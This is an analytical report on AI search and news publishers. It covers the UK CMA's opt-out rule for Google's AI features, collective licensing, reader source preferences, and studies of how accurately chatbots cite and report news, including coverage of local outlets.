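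The right to refuse has several gaps. Google doesn't have to remove content that a model has already learned from, and it can still use open-source datasets that contain withheld pages. A publisher can't accept AI Overviews while refusing AI Mode, because the CMA thought separate choices would make the controls too complicated. The requirement also covers only answers shown to people in the UK, although Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). The CMA gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, with three more months for the page-level control, according to its August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

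If a publisher lets Google use its work, Google must take reasonable steps to attribute that work clearly and accurately in its AI answers, and to give users a clear way to reach the original. Many respondents wanted the CMA to require "prominent" attribution or set a minimum standard. The CMA declined because a prescribed design might make answers worse or slow innovation, and it lets Google weigh attribution against user experience, "design aesthetics" and source diversity. The *Courier* therefore has a right to a correct name and a working link when Google uses its story, but not to a place in the answer.

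Enforcement also does fairly little for a single newspaper. Google has to explain how publishers can report wrong or missing attribution, but the CMA refused to require a complaints process because Google's index covers several billion websites. Publishers are entitled to figures for how often their pages appear in AI answers and how often people click, but Google can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher may not know which of the two sends it readers.

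The main weakness is what publishers lose by refusing. InternetUA reported in *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026) that sites that opt out get no traffic or impressions from Google's AI features. If the *Courier* withholds its investigation, Google can still answer the ferry question from the company, the broadcaster and the agency. If the agency has rewritten the *Courier*'s findings, Google can use that version, and the *Courier* gets no link or credit. If nobody has rewritten them, the answer the resident gets will mention only spare parts.

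Publishers told the CMA that they might feel unable to opt out in practice. Google has also reportedly threatened to keep publishers out of its pilot AI deals if they opt out (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). Tobitt reports that senior publishers heard at a trade conference in June that it would be a waste if none of them tried the new controls.

The CMA replies that the right to refuse is worth having even if publishers seldom use it, because it strengthens their negotiating position. It has not required Google to pay, though it says it will bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed. The bargaining argument holds only if many publishers could plausibly refuse at once. Google can do without one weekly paper, but it would struggle to answer questions about British news if most newsrooms withheld their work.

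### Paying publishers together

Publishers can get that combined strength through collective licensing, in which one body negotiates with AI companies for many publishers and divides the money among them. Songwriters' societies collect royalties from radio stations in much the same way. IPPR wants the government to require fair payment and help set up these agreements. According to the Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?*, IPPR also suggests a taskforce with an independent chair and members from broadcasting, print and local news. In March the European Parliament backed collective licences for each sector in a non-binding report, which interface cites. The Parliament also wanted AI providers to compensate news outlets whose traffic and revenue they demonstrably divert.

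Individual deals tend to favour large publishers. The named members of Google's paid AI pilot include *Der Spiegel*, *El País*, the *Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, according to PPC Land (2026). A contract with the *Courier* would take lawyers nearly as long to draft as one with the *Guardian* and bring in far fewer articles. IPPR wants collective deals to include a wide range of publishers. A single contract covering both papers would also avoid the cost of drafting one for each.

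A collective licence doesn't settle how to divide the money, however. If a scheme pays a penny per citation and the ferry investigation is cited in 3,000 answers, which is a lot for a small town, the *Courier* earns £30. Paying by the number of articles would favour the news agency and the big newspaper chains. A minimum payment for every newsroom would help the *Courier* most, but somebody would have to define a newsroom, which raises the same argument about who qualifies.

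Payment can also distort the choice of sources. If the engine's operator pays a fee for each citation, citing the *Courier*'s investigation costs money, while citing the ferry company's statement or the forum thread is free. A flat annual fee for the whole catalogue avoids this, because the operator pays the same whichever articles the engine uses. But it also gives the operator no new reason to favour the *Courier*. Licensing may keep the paper in business and make the investigation available to the engine, and even then the answer may omit the corrosion.

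Another difficulty is that publishers may stay out of the scheme. IPPR found the BBC missing entirely from ChatGPT and Gemini, and attributed this partly to the BBC's efforts to block AI companies. It concluded that ChatGPT appeared to be respecting the BBC's wishes, to the public's detriment. Supporters of licensing hope that a fair price would bring such publishers back. If it didn't, the remaining option would be to compel them to take part, as must-offer duties do in television law.

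Publishers' right to refuse is even weaker outside Google Search. They mostly rely on robots.txt, a file listing the pages crawlers should not visit, which crawlers can ignore. Brooker cites a publishing executive who had seen AI companies ignore it and scrape the site more than 12 million times in three months. A company that can take articles for free has little reason to buy a licence, so collective licensing probably needs enforceable copyright rules behind it. The European Commission has been investigating since December 2025 whether Google breaks competition law by using publishers' content in AI answers without paying them or letting them opt out. Interface expects the EU to give a clearer answer on payment than Britain, but notes that complex cases can take five years.

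Public money could fund reporting that licences would not pay for, such as a weekly paper's search for an inspection report. IPPR would use it to back an AI news service led by the BBC. Interface cites Denmark, which already subsidises private news. It also suggests a digital tax on large platforms as another source of funding.

These plans involve the state again, since somebody has to decide which outlets get the money, and a publicly funded BBC service could take readers from the *Courier*. The supporters' best reply is that a subsidy differs from a ranking order because residents could ignore the BBC's service and it would not remove any source from another company's answers. That reply is stronger for a new service than for grants to newspapers, because a hostile minister could cut a paper's grant after it embarrassed the government.

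### Letting readers choose

From 8 May 2027, Article 20 of the European Media Freedom Act (2024) will give people in the EU the right to "easily change the configuration, including default settings" of any device or interface that controls access to "media services providing programmes" (quoted by informitv). The usual example is a connected television, on which a viewer could move a favourite channel's app to the front.

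The law firm Taylor Wessing reads "user interface" as including apps and websites, which might cover chatbots. But the word "programmes" fits television and radio better than newspapers. A chatbot that writes its own account of the ferry story also arguably doesn't control access to a programme. The article therefore gives a reader little basis for demanding the *Courier* in AI answers.

The closest existing tool, Google's Preferred Sources, is voluntary. Readers name outlets, and Google shows those outlets more often in Top Stories, the row of news reports in its search results. In May 2026 Google extended the setting to AI Overviews and AI Mode, where it puts a "Preferred" label on links from the chosen outlets, according to Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*. The label helps a reader spot the *Courier* when the engine has already cited it, but Google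 doesn't promise that the engine will cite the paper more often.

The choice is also limited to whole domains or subdomains, according to PPC Land, so readers cannot pick a folder within one. If the *Courier*'s owner moved it into a folder on a regional group's website, its readers could choose only the group's whole site.

Google reported that users had picked nearly 90,000 different sources as of December 2025. *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) gives a total of more than 600,000 for August 2026. An outlet counts once whether one reader or a million readers pick it, so the August total could come from 150,000 people who each picked four different sites, or from several hundred million people whose choices overlapped. Those 150,000 people would be 0.006% of the 2.5 billion who use AI Overviews each month. So nobody outside Google knows how widely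 people use the setting.

Google also says people click through to a site twice as often when it is one of their preferred sources. It hasn't disclosed the baseline, and people who choose an outlet probably visit it often anyway.

The most serious objection to user choice is that it reinforces readers' existing preferences. PPC Land describes choosing a source as "an act of confirmation, not discovery", because a reader has to know an outlet before selecting it. The setting does not help a resident who has never heard of the *Courier*. Someone who distrusts the national broadcaster could also choose only outlets that agree with them.

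Google's design reduces the second problem. Its launch post, *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search*, says that readers still see other sites, and that over half of early testers chose four or more sources. Many people who get news from chatbots also seem to want more than one account. According to the Reuters Institute, 35% of them use chatbots to compile stories from different outlets, and a setting for choosing sources could help them do that.

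Interface's proposal deals better with discovery. As AI answers become more personal, it would use the labels to offer readers a choice of source types. A resident could then ask for local newspapers in every answer about Kelmouth without knowing what the local paper is called. The engine would have to apply that request when it selects pages, since a badge on a link doesn't affect which pages are selected, and somebody would have to classify the *Courier* as a local newspaper. The choice would also help only people who open the settings, because everyone else would get the company's default.

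## How good are the news sources that AI engines cite now?

A prominence rule would change which outlets engines use, so the case for one depends partly on how badly engines choose them today. An engine answering a question about the Kelmouth ferry could rely on a poor source, such as the forum thread. It could also miss the *Courier*'s investigation, or use it but misreport it, for example by placing the corrosion in the propeller. A rule favouring listed sources might push out the forum thread, and might bring in the *Courier* if the paper were on the list, but it would not make the engine report the investigation more accurately.

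Most headline figures about AI and news combine these faults. This helps explain why a 2025 study found serious problems in nearly half of all answers, while another from early 2026 found that the best chatbots were right more than 90% of the time.

### How often answers go wrong

The less favourable figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the EBU produced with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Some organisations added their own questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. Their journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether it confused opinion with fact or attributed opinions to the broadcaster.

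The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The sourcing figure is weaker evidence for a prominence rule than it appears, because the journalists were mainly judging whether the cited source supported the claim. An answer would fail if it cited an excellent newspaper for something the paper never reported, and might pass if it faithfully summarised a mediocre website.

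Gemini also raises the average rate of sourcing problems. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The combined rate for those three was 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it often credited a broadcaster by name while linking to someone else's page or to nothing.

The study can't show which outlets the engines would have picked unprompted, because each question began with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible" (DW is Germany's international broadcaster). The EBU thinks this instruction may have caused some of Gemini's false attributions. The broadcasters were also judging how AI companies handled the broadcasters' own journalism, and in the same report the EBU asks regulators to consider the prominence of public service content. The share of answers with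 a significant issue ranged from 26% at one organisation to 67% at another. The EBU says this may be partly because journalists applied the scale differently.

The products have also changed since then. The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier, and the share of answers with a significant issue in its results fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested newer models on narrower questions. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected each day's stories from six BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. An AI model turned the stories into 150 multiple-choice questions a day, each about one detail, such as the city hosting a round of peace talks. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search on. Four got more than 90% right, from 95.6%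 for Gemini 3 Flash to 90.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in between. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%.

People don't give a chatbot five answer options when they ask about the news. In a one-day check in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% without them, although the strongest models lost only 11 to 13 percentage points. The scoring also ignores whether the cited page supports the answer, which was the EBU journalists' main complaint. A chatbot that picks the right city earns the point even if the page it cites never mentions the talks.

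The researchers also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the same subject that gave different details. It had found the right page but misread it in only 3.3%. Three AI models did the sorting, and all three agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but failures to find the right source clearly outnumber failures to read it correctly. With web search switched off, the same chatbots answered only 51% to 61% of the English-language questions correctly.

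This supports the broadcasters' belief that the choice of sources matters. But the test used the BBC's version as the correct answer. In one question, the BBC's rounded figure of 2,500 miles for the India–Bangladesh border counted as correct, and the standard figure of 4,096 km (about 2,545 miles) counted as wrong. A rule that made engines use BBC pages would therefore raise scores on this test almost by definition.

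### How often engines cite poor sources

Counting citations gives more direct evidence of how engines choose sources. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from a website where people compare answers from two AI systems side by side. The answers came from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets, since most people asked about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment.

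OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's engines mostly relied on reputable outlets when they cited news. Existing quality ratings, drawn largely from fact-checkers and media-rating organisations, covered about four-fifths of their news citations. Among the rated citations, 96.2% of OpenAI's, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's went to high-quality outlets. However, the news site that Google's models cited most, indiatimes.com, was rated low. The ratings apply to whole websites, so they can miss a bad article in a good newspaper.

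AI engines may cite better sources than the ordinary search results they replace. Huang and colleagues found that 7.2% of the citations from OpenAI's search model went to news outlets and 0.1% to social media and forums, compared with 1.7% and 13.4% for Google's ordinary results. Google's AI Overviews were closer to its ordinary results, with 8.5% of citations going to social media and forums. The questions came from a collection made around 2018 and few concerned current events, so these figures are only a rough guide to the sources engines cite for news.

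In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a less reassuring audit of seven chatbots' answers about elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local news outlet, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In Kelmouth, the ferry company might secretly fund a website called the *Kelmouth Gazette*, and an engine might cite it as if it were a second town newspaper.

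NewsGuard counted answers containing at least one such link, so its figure doesn't mean nearly half of all citations were partisan. NewsGuard also sells labels for news sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But its result is probably compatible with Yang's. Political groups have good reason to imitate a local paper before an election, but little reason to do so on subjects such as technology or films. Quality ratings may also miss sites that are new or very small. Engines could therefore cite good sources most of the time and still be easy to mislead on subjects where someone is trying to mislead them.

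Requiring engines to cite a listed source would not solve this, because the *Gazette* could still appear beside that source. Regulators would also need a rule against presenting such sites as independent news, or a label showing who funds them.

Engines also cite AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 English-language questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, and it classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT and 27.8% for Copilot. Politics had the lowest share of the three subjects, at 11.1%.

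The true share of AI-generated pages could be higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, though it made no mistakes on 400 texts whose origin the researchers knew. But AI-generated pages can be accurate, and some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers. The questions were also more about general knowledge than news, and few of the 25 most-cited sites were news outlets.

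Those 25 sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. The rest came from more than 1,700 sites, about two-thirds of which supplied only one page each. A rule that reserved places for well-known outlets would probably displace some of these pages, but it would also displace small sites that do their own reporting, such as the *Courier*'s.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tried to score source quality directly. The researchers work mainly at Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI systems. In May 2026 they gave 3,135 prompts on political topics to four leading models with web search available. An AI judge, calibrated against experts' decisions, classified each cited source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal, and flagged state-controlled media outlets. A formula turned these judgements into a score out of 100, and the models averaged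 between 73.7 and 81.5.

The score depends on the type of source an engine cites, so careful and careless newspapers count the same. It doesn't yet penalise invented sources, and it leaves out answers that cite nothing.

Experts can also disagree about how to rate a news outlet. *NewsBench* gives Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, as an example of an outlet whose editorial independence is compromised by state control. But the ratings that Yang used class Al Jazeera's website as high-quality, and it was one of the three news sites that Google's models cited most. Anyone drawing up a list for a prominence rule would have to settle cases like this.

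Companies may have little commercial reason to improve the news sources their engines cite. Yang studied 1,534 cases in which users chose between two answers that both cited news. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets significantly affected the choice, though users tended to prefer the longer answer. These findings may not hold more widely, and they don't show that engines now cite much inaccurate news.

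### Good sources, misreported

In *NewsBench*, models rank quite differently on source quality than on accuracy, which suggests that better sources don't reliably lead to more accurate answers.

| Model | Average source quality (out of 100) | Answers with no false claim | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 4.30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 3.07% |
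| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% | 0.85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 3.62% |

Claude cited the best sources on average but still made at least one false claim in about four answers out of ten. GPT-5.5 cited weaker sources and made far fewer errors. Four models are too few to rule out a link between sources and accuracy. The accuracy scores are also less reliable than the source scores, because the experts often disagreed about which claims were false. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 when they sorted sources into types. The AI judge also rejected some claims that the experts had accepted.

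These answers averaged between 11 and 19 checkable claims each, so an engine that is wrong about one claim in thirty will still make an error in many answers. That is the main reason the *NewsBench* results look so much worse than the multiple-choice results, which tested one fact at a time.

The EBU study gives examples of engines distorting good reporting. Asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity changed the words of a union leader whom the BBC had quoted accurately, and added two quotations that the BBC couldn't find anywhere. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events. The cited source said that researchers had studied only 29 of the events in detail and found an effect in 25 of them. Both engines had a suitable source, so a prominence rule would not have prevented these errors.

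A listed outlet can also be the wrong source for a particular question. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini drew its answer from one of the broadcaster's satirical segments and presented the jokes as fact. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Both outlets would almost certainly be on a list of trusted broadcasters, and a system that checked only the outlet's name would have counted both citations as successes.

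Some distortions come from what the engine leaves out. Copilot based an answer on a Czech radio debate between two people with opposing views and reported only one person's view. Huang and colleagues looked for this kind of selection across many answers. They split each summary into single factual statements and used software to judge which of the cited pages supported each one. Google's AI Overviews drew 13.8 percentage points less from pages with a negative tone. The *Courier*'s article about a corroded hull would be such a page. The software assessed only tone and overlap, so the study can't show whether the neglected pages deserved more space.

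The advantage of long pages in the same test is less certain than it appears. The researchers measured each page by its best-matching passage, and a long page has more chances to contain a close match. When they averaged across passages instead, short pages were no longer at a disadvantage.

Some errors start with a mistake in the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues inserted a false detail into questions about real events, such as asking about the survivors of an avalanche when the article had described the victims. Four chatbots answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4) of the altered ones. The test used only 100 questions per model, all in English and written to mislead. But a Kelmouth resident who asks why the council cancelled the ferry, when the company has only suspended it, could get a confident explanation of a cancellation that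 never happened. Even an accurate listed source might not prevent this, because the chatbots often accepted the false detail.

### Good sources, missing

Engines differ most in which reputable outlets they leave out. IPPR tested 100 news queries, analysed more than 2,500 links and found that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most widely used news source. The *Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's. Perplexity cited the BBC for 36% of queries, and Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of the queries where they appeared, even though Google also makes Gemini.

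IPPR's experiment was small. It used 100 randomly generated queries, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of them. Even so, the BBC's complete absence probably has more to do with its efforts to block AI companies than with chance.

ChatGPT still gave its users reasonable sources. After the *Guardian*, the outlets it used most were Reuters, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*. The test by Suzgun and colleagues suggests that the BBC's absence may reduce accuracy only slightly on major stories. Every question in the test came from a BBC article. Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers, yet they got 90.4% and 85.0% of the questions right. Other outlets had usually reported the same facts.

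That reasoning doesn't apply to the *Courier*. When the BBC is missing, an engine can often find the same facts at Reuters, but if only the *Courier* has the inspection report, no other page has the facts about the hull. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots most often failed to find relevant pages when asked about very local details or little-known people. A prominence rule for national broadcasters would help most with stories that several engines already cover adequately, unless those broadcasters had also reported the local story.

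The clearest case of missing sources involves language. All six chatbots did worst on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. They could read and write Hindi well enough, but their searches often returned English pages that covered the same subject with different facts. For instance, the BBC's Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English maritime sites gave 10% to 12%, and the chatbots used the English figure.

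English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for the Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations. The leading Indian outlets each had between 2.1% and 2.5%, and only one of the top three publishes mainly in Hindi. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a reader in India would see. The BBC's Hindi service also covers more local news, transport and education, subjects on which the chatbots did worse in every language. The gap narrowed but didn't disappear when the researchers compared questions on the same topic.

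The Hindi result is probably the strongest evidence in these studies for some kind of source rule, because the chatbots used a foreign source when competent local reporting was available. But the chatbots answered French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions nearly as well as English ones, so a rule for every language would be hard to justify on this evidence. Requiring chatbots to search first in the language of the question might solve much of the problem without anyone naming a preferred outlet.

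Engines also concentrate their citations on a few outlets. In Yang's data, Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and the Associated Press another 12.2%. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. OpenAI's models also had the highest share of high-quality outlets, so a narrow selection can be good. But a story that Reuters misses is more likely to be missing from their answers, and a short list of broadcasters would narrow the selection further.

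The cited outlets also lean left, at least by American standards. Yang scored each outlet by who shares its links on Twitter, using accounts matched to US voter records. Depending on the AI company, centrist outlets received 72.8% to 85.2% of news citations, left-leaning outlets 14.5% to 26.3%, and right-leaning outlets at most 1.2%. The tilt remained after Yang adjusted for the subject and type of question.

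The method has limits, especially outside the United States. It classes Spain's *El País*, the Russian business site RBC and the internet-joke site Know Your Meme as left-leaning because of the politics of the Americans who share them. Audits of Google search results have found a similar tilt, so the tilt in AI engines may come from search. Nobody has established what a balanced set of citations would look like, since an engine that gave each side equal space might have to cite some less reliable outlets.

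IPPR found a similar pattern in Britain. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in 58% of answers, the *Telegraph* in 4%, GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Yang's American scoring places the *Guardian* in the centre, so it may understate a tilt that British readers would recognise.

A list of broadcasters with a duty of impartiality could dilute this by bringing the BBC or ITV into more of ChatGPT's answers. It wouldn't help the *Telegraph*, and if the BBC took one of the few places, right-leaning newspapers might appear even less often. A longer list of all recognised news publishers would make the *Telegraph* and the *Mail* eligible, but ChatGPT could comply by continuing to cite the *Guardian*.

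## Do local and smaller outlets lose out?

Adding local papers to a prominence list helps them only if engines cite them. Researchers have compared domestic and foreign news in AI answers across many countries, but the evidence on town and regional papers is thin, and much of it comes from a company that works in AI search visibility.

### Domestic news in Latin America

Kerche and colleagues ran the most careful test. For Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti, they collected each country's 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned events from GDELT, a database of news coverage around the world. They removed events that didn't properly concern the country, which left 1,901. An AI model turned the headlines into questions, which the researchers sent to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models with web search, in 49,207 requests.

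The study uses "local" to mean domestic, so an outlet counts as local if it comes from the country where the event happened. The researchers identified each outlet's country mainly from web addresses, registration records and traffic, and checked the 500 most-cited outlets by hand. Under this definition, a São Paulo newspaper counts as local for an event in a village in the Brazilian Amazon. In Kelmouth, the national broadcaster and the *Courier* would both count as local.

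The researchers also varied the user's location and language. For searches made from the country concerned in its own language, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. All four models returned a smaller share. The table shows the difference between each model and the average search engine, in percentage points.

| User | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Grok 3 | Perplexity |
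|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local (in the country, local language) | −9.2 | −3.6 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora (in the US, local language) | −4.1 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist (in the country, English) | +1.0 | +5.9 | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner (in the US, English) | −0.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

Three of these differences, GPT-4o mini's for the diaspora and Claude's for tourists and for foreigners, are too small to distinguish from zero. Only local users, the people most likely to need domestic news, lost it with every model.

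The models didn't always draw on a narrower range of outlets than the search engines, however. The study's "effective number" of outlets is lower when the same few names keep coming up. For local users asking about one country, it was 16 for GPT-4o mini, 18 for Perplexity, 29 for Claude and 42 for Grok, compared with 24 for Google and 54 for Bing. For English questions, every model drew on fewer outlets than any of the search engines.

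The events date from 29 April to 29 May 2025, and all four models are now old. The researchers could count only cited sources for GPT-4o mini but counted every page retrieved for the other models, so the models' figures are not strictly comparable. Some questions had little to do with the country they were filed under. One published example, filed under Mexico, is about weekend events in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest. Such questions make the 41.3% hard to interpret, but they matter less for the gap between search engines and models, because both answered the same questions.

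### Evidence from other countries

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared AI citations with web traffic in 77 countries. It measured concentration by adding up the squares of outlets' percentage shares, so ten equal outlets score 1,000 and five score 2,000. In the typical country, Grok's citations scored 1.23 times as high as traffic. Gemini's scored 2.08 times as high, roughly equivalent to halving the number of equal-sized outlets. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so the engines were not simply citing the outlets people visit most. But the questions were mostly in English and weighted towards the United States, and any system that cites few sources will tend to look concentrated.

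A study of Microsoft's Copilot in Australia has had more publicity but is weaker evidence. The University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026) reports that researcher Timothy Koskie collected 434 news summaries, and that only about a fifth linked to Australian media. According to conference notes on snurb.info, he ran the prompts twice a day for 30 days from computers in Sydney. But he used seven prompts that Copilot recommended, such as a request for the day's top global stories, and an Australian newspaper would also fill much of its world news page from foreign agencies.

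More worryingly, the summaries rarely mentioned Australia's regions, although global prompts are a poor test of that too. Koskie did the research in 2024, according to *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds* (Birmingham, 2026). Microsoft has since signed a licensing deal that lets Copilot summarise journalism from the Australian broadcaster Nine (McNamara, 2026, *Does AI have a place in the newsroom?*). The deal may bring in more Australian links, but they would come from one of the country's largest media companies.

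### Stating a place and connecting from one

An answer engine can get a user's location from the app or infer it from the internet connection. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, tested the two methods separately in October 2026. They wrote 300 questions that named no place. Some asked for something nearby, some had answers that vary by place, such as the sales tax on a car, and some had nothing to do with place. Because an engine's sources vary even between identical requests, they sent each request twice and measured how much more the sources changed when the location did.

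ChatGPT's sources changed with the declared city. On a scale where 0 means no effect, the difference for questions about something nearby was 0.14 between two American cities and 0.28 between cities in different countries. Connecting from a different country without declaring a location made no difference. Gemini's sources did not change with declared coordinates but did change with the country of the connection. The difference was 0.43 for questions about something nearby and 0.23 even for questions unrelated to place. Gemini's results were the same for New York and Los Angeles.

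The wording of the searches helps explain the contrast. ChatGPT included the user's declared location in every search it wrote for a question about something nearby. Gemini often added the country but never a city. Suppose a Kelmouth resident asks, "Why is the ferry still not running?" and the app has passed on their location. ChatGPT would probably search for the Kelmouth ferry, while Gemini might search for ferry cancellations in the UK and describe a different ferry.

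When it had no declared location, ChatGPT responded to 63% of the nearby questions by asking for a ZIP code or city. This is reasonable, and a rule could require it.

The researchers asked no questions about news and used small models through programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps. Gemini may locate people more precisely on a home connection than it did in the experiment. The experiment can't show whether citing more local sources means citing more local journalism. ChatGPT cited a source naming the city or state in 79% of its nearby answers for American cities, but that figure would include sources such as a plumber's directory.

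### Towns and regional newspapers

Searchable, an AI search visibility company, ran the largest test of town-level questions. It put 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities to five AI assistants, 30,000 prompts in total (Waugh, 2026, *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*). ChatGPT cited national newspapers almost as often as local ones (18.8% against 21.2%). The only local title among ChatGPT's top 20 news sources was Wales Online, in 18th place.

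The competition came largely from official websites. ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%, apparently counting only questions about council business. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime. The 0.9% evidently measures something different from the other figure for local news, so the two can't be combined.

Official sources are often the best. A council knows when it will close a road, and a newspaper may only repeat the notice. But a council is unlikely to publish the case against its own planning decision, and a police force is a poor source on complaints about its officers. The ferry company's statement about spare parts has the same weakness. If local papers mostly lose out to official pages, a rule favouring national broadcasters doesn't address the main problem, though it might add a second account.

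Other town-level evidence is anecdotal or indirect. In November 2024, a journalist writing for Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, asked ChatGPT's new search feature what was happening in St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami. It returned national titles and property blogs but not Florida's largest newspapers. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, found regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver "essentially absent" from four models' answers. However, they counted those mentions with web search switched off, took all their test stories from national outlets, and say they did not test local coverage.

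Local papers probably lose out, but nobody has shown by how much. Researchers could measure this convincingly by asking several engines about stories that a local paper broke and recording whether the paper, another outlet's rewrite or neither appeared in the answers.

### Why small outlets drop out

Kerche and colleagues could not tell at which stage the models lost domestic sources, because AI companies reveal little about how their models search. Several causes are plausible, and some would need different remedies.

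One explanation is that small places have fewer web pages to find. In Latin America, the share of domestic news roughly followed the number of websites registered under each country's own domain, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50% on every system. A sample of nine countries is too small to separate this effect from those of wealth or the size of the press. Sometimes there is no local reporting at all. Rebuild Local News (2026), an American coalition, told the US Senate that about 3,500 newspapers had disappeared in twenty years, more than 40% of the total.

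The engine's own search terms also affect which sources it uses. English searches displaced Indian reporting in the Hindi test described earlier, and place names seem to matter too. In Chen and Koudas's experiment, ChatGPT's sources for two locations differed by 0.37 when its searches named both places and by 0.17 when they named neither. This cause would be fairly easy to fix, since the engine would only have to write better queries.

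A paywall seldom keeps a widely covered story out of an AI answer, but the answer can credit another outlet instead. Bridgman and Owen gave four models web access and asked about 140 articles from seven Canadian outlets. The answers covered an article's distinctive reporting in 64% of cases when it came from a paywalled outlet and 70% when it came from a free one. For most stories, the models could find a free version elsewhere. A paywall can still keep out an exclusive that nobody has rewritten, because there is no free version to find.

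Suzgun and colleagues found that most models reached correct answers about BBC stories through secondary sources. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, far more than the others, possibly because its crawler followed the BBC's restrictions less strictly. The BBC can survive an uncredited story better than a weekly paper can. Even when nothing blocks the original, a larger site can get the credit. An agency's rewrite of the *Courier*'s investigation, for example, could crowd out the original, but none of these studies counted how often that happens.

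### A national list, a local quota or a rule about place

A national list would help most where foreign outlets crowd out domestic ones. If every answer about Peru had to cite a Peruvian broadcaster, the domestic share that Kerche and colleagues measured would rise, even if the broadcaster replaced a newspaper in Cusco. A regulator using that measure could report a success while regional papers were cited less often.

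The same conflict would arise in Britain, because a short answer may not have room for both the national broadcaster and the *Courier*. The BBC already receives 40% of the traffic to UK news sites whose owners Carragher could identify, so it needs less help reaching readers than a weekly paper does. Its supporters can reply that AI engines don't reflect this popularity, since IPPR found the BBC missing from ChatGPT and Gemini answers. That is a fair argument for citing the BBC on national stories, but its four sentences on the Kelmouth ferry would add little.

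A local quota would reserve citations for local journalism, for example one in every answer about news. It would protect the *Courier* from the national broadcaster, but a badly written one would also require a local paper in an answer about interest rates. An engine might meet the quota by citing a local paper from the other end of the country that had printed the agency's report. Where an area's last newspaper has closed, the engine would have to cite something else.

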